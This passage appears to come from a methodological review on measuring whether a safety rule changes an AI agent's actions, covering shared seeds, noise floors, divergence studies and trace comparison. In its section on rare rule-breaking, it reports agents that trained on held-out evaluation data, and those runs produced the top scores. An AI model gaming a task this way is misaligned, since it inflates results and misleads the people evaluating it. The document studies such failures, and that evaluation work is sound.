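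Both arms should also use the same hardware layout. Large models often run on several GPUs at once (tensor parallelism), and the number of GPUs affects how the software groups the sums. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, batch-invariant kernels handle changes in batch size but not in the number of GPUs. Running the constrained arm on four GPUs and the unconstrained arm on eight would bring back the noise that the tester had tried to remove.

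### What temperature zero does and doesn't do

Temperature zero removes the sampler's random draws but not the rounding differences, as the Feynman experiment shows. These differences can then change a choice only when the top options are nearly tied, whereas at higher temperatures they have a small chance of changing any uncertain choice. Suppose the model gives "move" 70% and "delete" 30%, and rounding shifts the log-odds (the difference between the two log-probabilities) by 0.01. At temperature zero the agent still moves the folder, because the log-odds are 0.85, much larger than the shift. At temperature 1 with shared noise, the choice changes in about 0.2% of cases, since the shift alters each probability by roughly 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.01.

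The more serious problem is that an agent follows a different policy at temperature zero than at temperature 1. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so a rule can have a large effect on the deployed agent and none on the agent under test, or the reverse. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for a single-token decision.

| Chance of deletion at temperature 1, without the rule | With the rule | Effect at temperature 1 | What happens at temperature zero |
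|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 25 points lower | Never deletes in either arm |
| 52% | 48% | 4 points lower | Always deletes without the rule, never with it |
| 90% | 60% | 30 points lower | Always deletes in both arms |

A test at temperature zero would detect an effect only in the second row, where the rule's real effect is smallest. In the first row, the tester would conclude that the rule was never triggered, although without the rule the deployed agent deletes the folder in three runs out of ten.

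For an agent deployed at temperature 1, a shared seed at that temperature is a better control than temperature zero, because it makes runs repeatable without changing the policy. Temperature zero with deterministic software also gives only one distinct run per task.

### Which commercial models accept these settings

Most of these controls require running the model yourself. Companies that sell access to their models decide which settings a customer can change, and Anthropic has removed most of the relevant ones from its recent models.

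Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens). Some values return an error, and the guide lists no seed among the sampling settings. Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the permitted temperature for the previous model as 1.0 or unset, and its *Claude Fable 5* gives the same rule for the version released in June 2026. Customers therefore can't run these models at temperature zero.

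The change began with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI had already restricted temperature on its GPT-5 reasoning models in 2025. Some older models are still less restricted. For example, a late-2026 entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* mentions Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests with non-default temperatures.

Whether a forbidden setting causes an error or is ignored depends on the route the request takes. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many providers, documents an error for Fable 5.1. OpenRouter, a similar service, ignores the settings for Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, and also does so for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the request still succeeds, a tester could unknowingly publish results "at temperature zero" from a model that never used that setting.

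A tester might want to copy a run at step 20 and continue it with and without the rule, so that both arms share a long history. On Fable 5.2, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) and then sending back the model's earlier reasoning returns an error. Anthropic offers a setting that drops the reasoning instead, but this adds a second difference between the arms unless the tester drops it from both. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends adding a new system message for changed instructions and leaving the old ones alone. A tester could use this to add the rule to one copy at step 20 and a placebo sentence to the other, but not to remove a rule that was there from the start.

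According to the same Opus 5.5 page, the model's reasoning cannot be turned off and its text is hidden by default. The two runs may diverge in their reasoning long before their actions differ, so the tester can find the first different tool call but not the first different token.

With such a model, a tester can still give both arms the same tasks and environment randomness, but needs many runs of each arm to average out the sampling noise.

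### Telling a near-tie from a real shift

Even with an open-weight model and a shared seed, some rounding noise may remain, for example if the two arms have to run on different chips. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a score that helps separate this noise from a real change. They designed it to check whether companies that rent out language models run the model they advertise or a cheaper, compressed version, but the same calculation works for a safety constraint.

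The method compares a finished text with what a trusted copy of the model, the reference, would have picked with the same noise. For each token i, the reference computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for the token (its log-probability at temperature 1, apart from a constant shared by all tokens), T is the temperature, and gᵢ is the Gumbel noise from the shared seed. The reference picks the token with the largest z. The margin is how far the observed token falls short of it:

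margin = z(reference's token) − z(observed token)

If the two tokens are the same, the margin is 0. In the earlier folder example, the sums were −0.11 for deleting the folder, −0.61 for moving it and −0.84 for leaving it alone, so the reference deletes it. An observed run that moved the folder has a margin of 0.50.

A simple bound shows what that means. Suppose rounding changes each token's raw score by at most ε. The observed token had the largest sum in its own run. Going back to the reference can lower that sum by at most ε and raise the rival's by at most ε, so the margin can't exceed 2ε. If rounding never moves a score by more than 0.01, it can produce a margin of 0.02 but not 0.50. For a margin of 0.50, at least one score must have changed by 0.25 or more. (The bound doesn't cover tokens that top-p or top-k excludes in only one of the runs. Karvonen and colleagues treat those margins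 as infinite and then cap them.)

Nobody knows ε in advance. Karvonen and colleagues estimate the normal range by running the correct model on different chips, with different numbers of GPUs, and with different software. A tester can do the same with the unconstrained agent by recording the margin whenever two of its runs disagree. The noise floor then describes how large these margins are as well as how often the runs disagree.

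For each of three models, the researchers ran 2,000 chat prompts through nine configurations: the reference, four that differed from it only in hardware or software, and four with one wrong setting. Each configuration produced about a million tokens.

 

With the same seed at temperature 1, more than 98% of tokens matched the reference, but a long run could still diverge early. If exactly 2% of tokens differed, independently, half of all pairs would have diverged by token 35.

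The margins carry more information than the match rate. Compressing the model's weights to four bits each left most tokens unchanged, but the average margin over 300 tokens distinguished the compressed model from the correct one almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's saved attention data at lower precision, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Mismatched hardware made the method weaker. When both sides used the same setup, the average margin could reveal a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Pooling results from different GPUs widened the normal range so much that the average margin could no longer reveal this change.

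The replay also keeps one early difference in a long trace from spoiling the rest of the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues feed the finished text through the reference in one pass, so the reference scores each token given the text that actually came before it. A tester could replay the constrained agent's whole trace with the same noise but without the rule in the prompt, and look for large margins well after the first divergence.

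A large margin rules out rounding as the cause, but it doesn't show that the constraint's meaning mattered, because a placebo sentence can also move a token's score by 0.25. A small margin is ambiguous because a weak but real effect also shows up mainly at near-ties. The tester therefore has to compare many margins from runs with the constraint, with the placebo and with neither.

### What shared noise saves

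*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* tests how much a shared seed helps when two models answer the same questions. The main experiments used three Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with a single letter. The researchers ran every question with ten seeds at temperature 0.7, under both shared and independent noise.

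They then estimated the difference between two models from samples of different sizes and measured how far each estimate was from the one based on 1,000 samples. On college computer science questions, comparing the one- and three-billion-parameter models with shared noise took 40% fewer samples to reach an error of about 0.034. For the most similar models, the reduction reached 75%.

The paper proves that sharing noise always helps when a model has two possible one-token answers and the sampler has the stability property described earlier. If the models answer correctly with probabilities p and q, the probability that both are correct is pq with independent noise and the smaller of p and q with shared noise. For 0.70 and 0.72, shared noise raises this probability from 0.504 to 0.70 and cuts the variance of the difference between their scores from 0.412 to 0.020. In a case this simple, the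 tester could read the two probabilities directly and skip the sampling.

With more than two possible answers, the guarantee holds only if the two models are similar. On every prompt, the second model's probabilities must be within a certain distance of the first's. The proof shows that such a distance exists for any given first model, but doesn't give its size.

The experiments show the same limit. On GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (programming problems), the eight-billion-parameter model and its eight-bit version benefited from shared noise. Less similar pairs showed no positive correlation and needed as many samples as without shared noise. Among eight Qwen models, about 40% of pairs needed at least 10% fewer samples on the computer science questions.

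An agent with a filter and the same agent without it are nearly identical until the filter intervenes. But the 75% figure comes from one-letter answers, which are too short for the paired runs to drift apart. When an agent writes thousands of tokens, the runs have many chances to diverge, so the saving may be much smaller.

Both models also need the same vocabulary, because the sampler attaches a noise value to each token. Small differences can be worked around. One Mistral model has 768 more tokens than its predecessors, so the researchers gave those tokens zero probability in the older models. If the vocabularies are entirely different, they suggest converting both models to work character by character, but this requires approximations that could change the models' relative performance. Constraints such as filters, budgets and instructions avoid the problem because both arms use the same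 model.

The last experiment compared whole replies. The six Llama models answered 500 questions from real chatbot users with ten seeds each, and GPT-4o chose the better reply in each pair or declared a tie. With independent noise, the eight-billion-parameter model won 38.6% of its comparisons and its eight-bit version won 38.3%, and the two ranked joint first. With shared noise, they won 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model alone ranked first. Ties between these two models rose by 24%.

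This change is milder than the reversal in the paper's theoretical example, since neither model overtook the other. But a tester who reports that the constrained agent "won" 36% of comparisons still needs to state whether the two agents shared random noise.

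## Repeated-run studies: how early identical agents diverge

A tester who can't fully control the model's choices has to measure the noise floor by running the unchanged agent repeatedly. Software companies call this an A/A test because both arms are version A.

### What an A/A test catches

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested software that briefly takes over a simulated robot when it seems stuck. On a hammering task, 63.5% of the episodes that had failed without the software succeeded with it. But 43.2% of those episodes also succeeded when the researchers reran the unchanged robot from the same starting scene, so only the difference of about 20 percentage points is evidence that the software helped.

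The noise floor can also change over time. In eleven rounds of this task with identical code, the unchanged robot's success rate varied by 14.5 points, more than the researchers expected from chance. Testers should therefore measure the noise floor during the same period as the constrained runs rather than reuse an old figure.

Some experiments contain an A/A test by accident. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, compared an agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user, who gave feedback only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should have matched, since the temperature was zero and the user had not yet intervened. Yet on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), the first attempt passed in one arm and failed in the other. With a second model, the figure was 12.7%. Comparing an agent with and without a filter allows the same check, because any difference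 before the filter first intervenes is noise.

The floor also depends on the model. *EvoWeb* (2026), another web development test, repeated its full evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for its Opus 4.8.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimated that running every setting three times would cost about $7,500, so the researchers repeated all the unchanged agents but only some of the modified ones. Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it. With ten runs, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

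Error bars from a single set of runs don't replace this check. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) makes this point about its own results, which have confidence intervals but no matching A/A comparison.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues, whose Django example appeared at the start, tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures. The models were Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it trained for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, for a total of 60,000 runs. Automated tests determined which runs succeeded.

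Each combination's best and worst scores across its ten attempts differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran an agent once before and once after a change could therefore see a gain of several points from chance alone.

The typical standard deviation, 1.5 points, also gives an estimate of how often individual results change. A score averages 500 tasks, so its variance is the average variance within a task divided by 500. That makes the variance within a task about 0.11 (0.015² × 500) on average. The probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance, or about 22% for an average task. Outcomes vary similarly across the repeated attempts. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so 37% would have mixed results.

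At this noise level, detecting a two-point change with 80% probability requires about nine passes through the benchmark per arm, or 4,500 agent runs. Detecting a one-point change requires 36 passes, or 18,000 runs.

The researchers also found the first token at which each pair of runs differed. The table gives results for the simpler harness, with positions counted from the end of the shared prompt.

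| Model | Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation | Median first divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 points | token 5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 points | token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% | 0.7 points | token 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% | 1.2 points | token 32 |

The median pair diverged within the first 1% of the trace. If the chance of disagreement were the same at every token, a median divergence at token 5 would imply about a 13% chance per token, and a median at token 56 about 1.2%.

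Temperature zero delayed the first divergence, but the standard deviation of the scores stayed the same or rose in all six combinations of model and harness. Runs that match for 50 more tokens still have nearly the whole task left in which to diverge.

These medians don't carry over to other setups. In the Thinking Machines experiment, also at temperature zero, all the completions matched for the first 102 tokens.

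### The Django example, step by step

The task in the Django example was to change Paginator, a class that splits a long list into pages, so that an ordinary Python loop could loop over them. Both runs used Qwen3-32B and began with the same paragraph of reasoning, ending with the conclusion that the first step was to find the class.

After the runs diverged at "search for" versus "check", the one that failed guessed the right file, `paginator.py`, but inserted the new method where it caused a Python syntax error. The one that succeeded searched the whole `django/core/` directory and examined the code's structure more carefully. This pair had remained identical almost three times as long as the model's median pair at temperature zero.

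Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference in wording. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it, because either run could have gone wrong at many later points. A direct test would restart the model many times from each wording and compare the success rates. If the rates were equal, token 94 would be the first difference between the runs but not the reason one failed. The same test would work for the first difference between a constrained and an unconstrained run.

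### Actions can match for longer than words

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) compared actions instead of tokens. Four models each answered 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. They answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, using tools to search, retrieve a document and finish.

By the second step, the ten runs had taken different actions on 50.5% of questions with Llama 3.1 70B, but on 4% to 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Claude looks less stable on Mehta's other measure, the average agreement between pairs of runs, which was 74% by step 2. The two measures must count actions differently, so a noise floor for actions is meaningful only if we define what counts as the same action.

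Early divergence can also reflect short tasks. Yagubyan (2026) found in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* that 60% of first divergences came in the first two tool calls, but even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average.

### Which step separates the runs

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) looked for the step at which runs of a working business system diverged. The system answers questions about product documentation by searching for relevant pages and writing a reply. It answered each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings.

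It found the correct page in at least one of ten runs for 69.4% of questions and in all ten for 50.9%, so for 18.5% of questions, whether it found the page depended on the run.

The ten runs of each question form 45 pairs, for a total of 33,255 pairs. A language model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equivalent. The researchers set aside the equivalent pairs and assigned each of the remaining 8,092 (about 24%) to the first step at which the two runs acted differently.

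Some differences are easy to detect, such as three searches in one run and four in the other. To compare wording, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. For example, "admin usage reports" and "admin audit logs" share one word out of three and score 0.33, while "admin usage reports" and "usage reports dashboard" score 0.67. The thresholds were:

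- **Search terms:** different if the similarity is below 0.40. With several searches in a round, the software matches them up and uses the least similar match.
- **Reasoning:** different if the similarity is below 0.45.
- **Whole trace:** if no single step differs enough but the searches overall score between 0.40 and 0.85, the pair counts as "subtle wording". Above 0.85, the difference counts as arising when the system wrote its answer.

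| Where the runs first differed | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Searches | 43.9% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Writing the answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference was the number of searches in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that planning the searches is the main cause of inconsistent answers.

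The thresholds make that result more likely. Any difference in the number of searches counts, but a difference in reasoning counts only if it is large. A small change of wording like the one in the Django example could lead one run to issue an extra search, and the method would then attribute the divergence to the search. The total for searches also includes the subtle wording group. Excluding that group lowers the total from 43.9% to 33.8%. The researchers did not test other thresholds.

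The study also can't show that different search counts cause different answers, because it excluded pairs with equivalent answers. If those pairs differed in search count just as often, the count would do little to explain why answers differ. The researchers suggest testing for causation directly by fixing the number of searches and repeating the runs.

### Separating inconsistency from difficulty

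Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the intraclass correlation coefficient to separate differences in task difficulty from the agent's own inconsistency:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks' average scores, and σ_w² is the variance between repeated runs of the same task. The coefficient is 1 if repeated runs of a task always give the same result, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard and scores differ only by chance.

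The ICC is also the correlation between two runs of the unchanged agent on the same task. With an ICC of 0.63, an A/A comparison therefore has a correlation of 0.63 from sharing tasks alone, without shared seeds.

The researchers ran most questions 64 times. The table covers the hardest level of GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and a sample from FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. All four agents could search the web. The last column is calculated from the published variances, using 2σ_w² as the probability that two runs disagree.

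| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

Two GPT-5 runs on GAIA disagree about twice as often as two GPT-4o runs, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as greater consistency. GPT-4o's ICC is lower because it fails nearly every question, so its results hardly vary, and the little variation it has is mostly chance. A tester who needs a noise floor should therefore report the within-question variance, σ_w². *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) uses the standard deviation within each case because it doesn't depend on how much the cases differ from one another.

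The ICC estimate is also too high when there are few runs. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-4o's ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs per task to 0.30 with 64. The formula estimates σ_b² from the tasks' average scores, and with T runs per task, those averages contain noise with variance σ_w²/T. Subtracting σ_w²/T corrects the estimate. Without the correction, the estimates settled after about 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

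The same calculation can show whether a change to an agent has a repeatable effect on particular tasks. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) compared research agents that chose their own documents and stopping point with versions that lost one or both choices, using three repeats with paired seeds. The ICC was about 0.68 for the effect of document choice on each question, but only 0.10 for the effect of the stopping rule. A single pair would therefore be weak evidence of which questions the stopping rule affects. The stopping rule could still have a reliable average effect, because the ICC is also low when an effect is similar on every question.

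### Rare rule-breaking

A few repeated runs can miss the behaviour that a safety test is meant to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. In ten of the 312 runs, the delivered program broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven with the highest scores.

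At that rate, ten runs would contain no violation about 72% of the time. A tester might then conclude that the agent never breaks the rule and that enforcing it would change nothing. Keeping only the best result would instead make violations look too common, since the highest scores came from runs that broke the rules.

### How little a first difference reveals

At DeepSWE-preview's rate of 13% disagreement per token, only about 0.1% of pairs of identical agents would still match at token 50. So if a constrained and an unconstrained run differ by then, that is almost no evidence that the constraint had an effect. Even if the constraint made every pair diverge by token 50, seeing a divergence would multiply the odds that it had an effect by only about 1.001.

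The position of the first difference is slightly more informative, but detecting a shift in its median from token 5 to token 4 would take roughly 300 pairs of each kind.

With separate seeds, a constrained and an unconstrained run can even agree more often than two unconstrained runs. Suppose the unconstrained agent has a 60% chance of moving a folder and a 40% chance of deleting it, and a rule changes these to 90% and 10%. The table shows how often two runs make the same choice.

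| Runs compared | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both without the rule | 52% | 100% |
| One with the rule, one without | 58% | 70% |
| Both with the rule | 82% | 100% |

The rule cuts deletions by three quarters. But when the two arms use separate random numbers, they agree more often than two runs of the unchanged agent do, so a tester who used only the unchanged agent as the noise floor could conclude that the rule had no effect.

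The solution is to compare the constrained agent with itself too. The average of the two agents' self-agreement rates is 67%, while the agents agree with each other 58% of the time, which is 9 points lower. For a single choice, this gap equals half the sum of the squared changes in the options' probabilities, so it is positive whenever the rule changes any probability. With shared random numbers, each agent always agrees with itself, so the drop from 100% to 70% agreement between the two agents shows the rule's effect directly.

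Measures of the whole run can be more informative. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) compared 60 pairs of coding agents that used the same harness and had nearly equal success rates but ran on different models. They used six measures, including the number of actions and how often the agent ran tests. To estimate the noise floor, they repeatedly split each agent's runs into two random halves.

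At least one measure differed significantly in 30.5% of these splits, close to the 26% expected from six independent tests at the 5% level. Three or more differed in only 0.78% of splits, compared with 96.7% of the real pairs. A tester who reports whichever measure changed would often mistake noise for an effect, but a difference on several measures is much harder to explain by chance. Adding a constraint is a smaller change than switching models, so its effect would probably be harder to detect.

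### What separate seeds leave unknown

The studies of first divergence did not use the same sampling seed for both runs in a pair. Bjarnason and colleagues report no seed, and Mehta used a new one for every run. A seed number in a dataset doesn't prove that anyone controlled the sampling. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, for example, state that their seed number was only a label that no code read.

These studies therefore measure the noise floor for independent runs. The floor with shared seeds could be much lower. In the main runs of Sheng and colleagues' hammering task, three attempts from the same starting scene did not all have the same outcome in 60% of scenes. When they also seeded the robot's sampling, all three attempts had the same outcome in each of the 100 scenes they tested. Their simulator was deterministic and they compared only success and failure, so an agent on a shared server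 may not repeat itself as well. Live tools can also make runs with the same seed differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a repeated run that uses a changing database or website is a different experiment unless the tester fixes or replays those inputs.

The coding study also can't show how much of the early divergence came from sampling. Lowering the temperature to zero moved DeepSWE-preview's median point of divergence from token 5 to token 56, but it also changed the agent's behaviour and cut its score by 11 points. A cleaner test would keep the deployed agent's temperature and compare the unchanged agent with itself twice, once with shared seeds and once with separate seeds. The shared-seed comparison would give the noise floor for a paired test, and the difference between the two comparisons would show how much noise sharing seeds removes.

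## Trace-comparison studies: differences in actions and differences in outcomes

Two runs of the same agent often differ in wording within a few dozen tokens, so testers need to compare them in ways that ignore harmless rephrasing. Testers can compare the tools each run used, the arguments of each call, the changes to the environment, or the final result. A constraint may have a large effect on one of these and none on another.

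### Five levels of comparison

Suppose the coding agent repairs the program in both arms, with these tool calls:

- **Without the rule:** `read(build.log)`, `list(project)`, `delete(cache)`, `build(app)`
- **With the rule:** `read(build.log)`, `list(project)`, `list(cache)`, `move(cache, old)`, `build(app)`

| Level | Measure | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Position of the first different token | Probably in the first few sentences of reasoning |
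| Action type | Edit distance between the lists of tool names | 2 edits |
| Action arguments | Shared arguments as a fraction of all distinct arguments | 1 (identical) for each of the three matching calls |
| Environment state | Items added, deleted or modified during the run | One run destroyed the folder's contents and the other kept them |
| Final outcome | Whether both runs succeed or both fail | Both succeed |

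Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Here the distance is 2, because the tester inserts the extra `list` and replaces `delete` with `move`. Yagubyan divides the distance by the length of the longer list, which gives 2/5 = 0.4, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity of 0.6.

To compare arguments, Yagubyan treats each one as a name-value pair. If one run lists a folder with `path=cache, hidden=yes` and the other with `path=cache, hidden=no`, the calls share one of three distinct pairs, so their overlap is 0.33. Calls to different tools should score 0 even if their arguments match. Otherwise, `read(path=cache)` and `delete(path=cache)` would count as identical.

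*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, measures the environment's state instead of the agent's calls. Its software copies the database tables before and after a run and lists the rows the agent added, deleted or modified. *AgentSkiller* (2026) also compares changes rather than final databases, because random identifiers can make equivalent results look different. A new record's identifier still appears among the changes, so the tester should exclude that field from the comparison.

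*AgentSkiller* accepts extra changes as long as the agent makes all the required ones, but in a constraint test the extra change may be the violation. The stricter evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also reports duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. A list of changes by file name would show only that `cache` had disappeared in both runs above, so the tester has to check whether its contents survive elsewhere.

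The simplest measure for comparing outcomes is the agreement rate, the share of pairs with the same result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, although two of its runs agree 68% of the time. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the agreement rate is easier to interpret.

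### Aligning runs of different lengths

Suppose one run calls `read`, `list`, `move`, `build` and `test`, and the other makes the same calls with an extra `search` after `read`. In a position-by-position comparison, all five positions after the first differ, but the edit distance is 1.

A standard method finds the edit distance by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits between the first i actions of one run and the first j actions of the other. D(i, 0) is i and D(0, j) is j, since each action needs one insertion or deletion. The other cells follow from

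D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two latest actions are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are to leave an action of the first run unmatched, to leave one of the second run unmatched, or to pair the two. The last cell gives the distance, and tracing the choices back through the table gives the alignment. The identical opening steps of two runs can always match each other, so alignment doesn't move the first divergence point. It changes how many of the later steps count as different.

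Other methods treat extra steps differently:

- **Longest common subsequence** keeps the longest list of actions that appears in both runs in the same order, and leaves everything else unmatched.
- **Needleman–Wunsch alignment**, which *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) applies to reasoning steps, allows partial matches. It has separate penalties for starting a gap and for extending it, so one long detour can cost less than several short ones.
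- **Dynamic time warping** lets one step match several steps in the other run. *TRACER* (2026) points out that comparing sequences point by point can overstate their differences when one runs ahead of the other.

Dynamic time warping can also hide differences that matter for safety. If the comparison uses only tool names, a run that deletes three folders in a row matches a run that deletes one, with a distance of zero. Edit distance would count two extra deletions.

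*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) limits this problem by aligning traces in stages. It compares agents with and without a "skill", a set of added instructions. This comparison closely resembles a test of a rule in the prompt. Dynamic time warping first matches broad phases of work, because the number of steps in a phase can vary for unrelated reasons. Within each phase, the software matches similarly worded passages of reasoning and compares the tool calls that follow. It records a divergence if the targets differ, if the content written to the same target differs, if similar actions have different results, or if an action appears in only one trace.

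Some differences between runs are brief. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) disturbs scientific agents during a task and compares each run with an undisturbed one. An effect is local if it stays within the turn where it first appears, recovered if it spreads to later turns and then disappears, and persistent if it remains in the final turn. Some effects appeared only several turns after the disturbance, when the agent reused the affected information. A rule could have a similar delayed effect if it changes what an agent writes in its notes and the agent relies on them much later.

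*Adaptive Semantic Branching* (2026) offers a way to find where a lasting difference begins. It aligns two chains of reasoning and looks for a boundary with similar steps before it and dissimilar steps after it. The formula also favours boundaries that split the chain fairly evenly. This suits the paper's goal of generating new answers but would bias an estimate of when a constraint took effect.

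### Yagubyan's study of repeated tool calls

Yagubyan measured tool order and arguments in repeated runs of the same agents. The 19 office tasks ranged from specific requests, such as telling Alice that a meeting had moved, to vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Six models attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so they added no randomness.

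Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90), and argument consistency averaged 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74).

| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Newer models have since replaced all six, so these figures can't serve as a noise floor for current agents.

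Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably choose the same tools in the same order but vary the details. The gap between the two scores is partly due to the method, which aligned arguments by step number. In the earlier example with the extra `search`, every call the runs have in common is identical, and tool-sequence similarity is 0.83. Argument consistency is only 0.2, because four of the five steps that both runs reach pair different tools. Yagubyan acknowledges this limitation. A tester can avoid it by aligning the tool names first and comparing arguments only between matched calls.

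Yagubyan suggests monitoring only the first two calls, since most first divergences came there. That would be a poor check on a safety rule, because two runs can read the same log and list the same folder before one of them deletes the folder.

The study also graded every run on whether it used the required tools, gave valid arguments and answered the request, and 77.1% were correct. Where a model's tool-sequence similarity on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Similarity had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Argument consistency had a correlation of 0.12, which could easily be chance.

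Part of the link between tool order and correctness may come from the grading, because a run that skips a required tool loses points for correctness and also resembles the other runs less. The kind of task may matter too, since vague requests lowered tool-sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52.

Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict failure. Whether an action breaks a safety rule, however, can depend entirely on its argument. `delete(cache)` and `delete(source)` use the same tool, but the second destroys the program.

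### Where the levels disagree

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which different action orders lead to the same outcome. One run books a hotel and then a flight, the other books the flight first, and both end with a confirmation.

Their measure pairs the actions of two runs step by step, without realigning them. A language model judges each pair as equivalent (0), contradictory (1) or neither (0.5). The measure adds up these scores, with each step counting 0.8 times as much as the one before, and averages the total over pairs of independent runs. In the booking example, the total is

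1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 0 = 1.8

The highest possible total for three steps is 2.44. The normalised edit distance is also high, at 0.67, but both runs call each tool the same number of times and end with the same bookings. The order of the calls would matter if the choice of flight determined the hotel dates, so the tester has to decide which calls are independent. *AgentSkiller* accepts independent calls in any order.

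Recursive semantic divergence is a poor fit for a constraint test for two reasons. The tenth action counts only 13% as much as the first, but a forbidden action may come late. The judge also labelled all 695 sampled pairs of calls to different tools as contradictions, so it would probably treat deleting the same file with two different tools as complete disagreement.

Rabanser and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 on general assistant and customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. The models repeated the same mix of action types much more reliably than the same order. Part of this gap comes from the measures. The study compared mixes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap, and compared orders with the normalised edit distance. The divergence can never exceed the edit distance,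 so the mix always looks at least as consistent as the order, and only the size of the gap is informative.

Reasoning can also change while the first action stays the same. In *AgentDiff* (unrelated to the *Agent-Diff* benchmark), Zhang and Guo (2026) rewrote questions without changing their correct answers. Across ten models, paraphrases and synonyms changed the agent's answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes of order, format or irrelevant detail, after matching for edit size. An irrelevant sentence may therefore disturb an agent less than an instruction would, so a placebo for a safety rule should be a real instruction.

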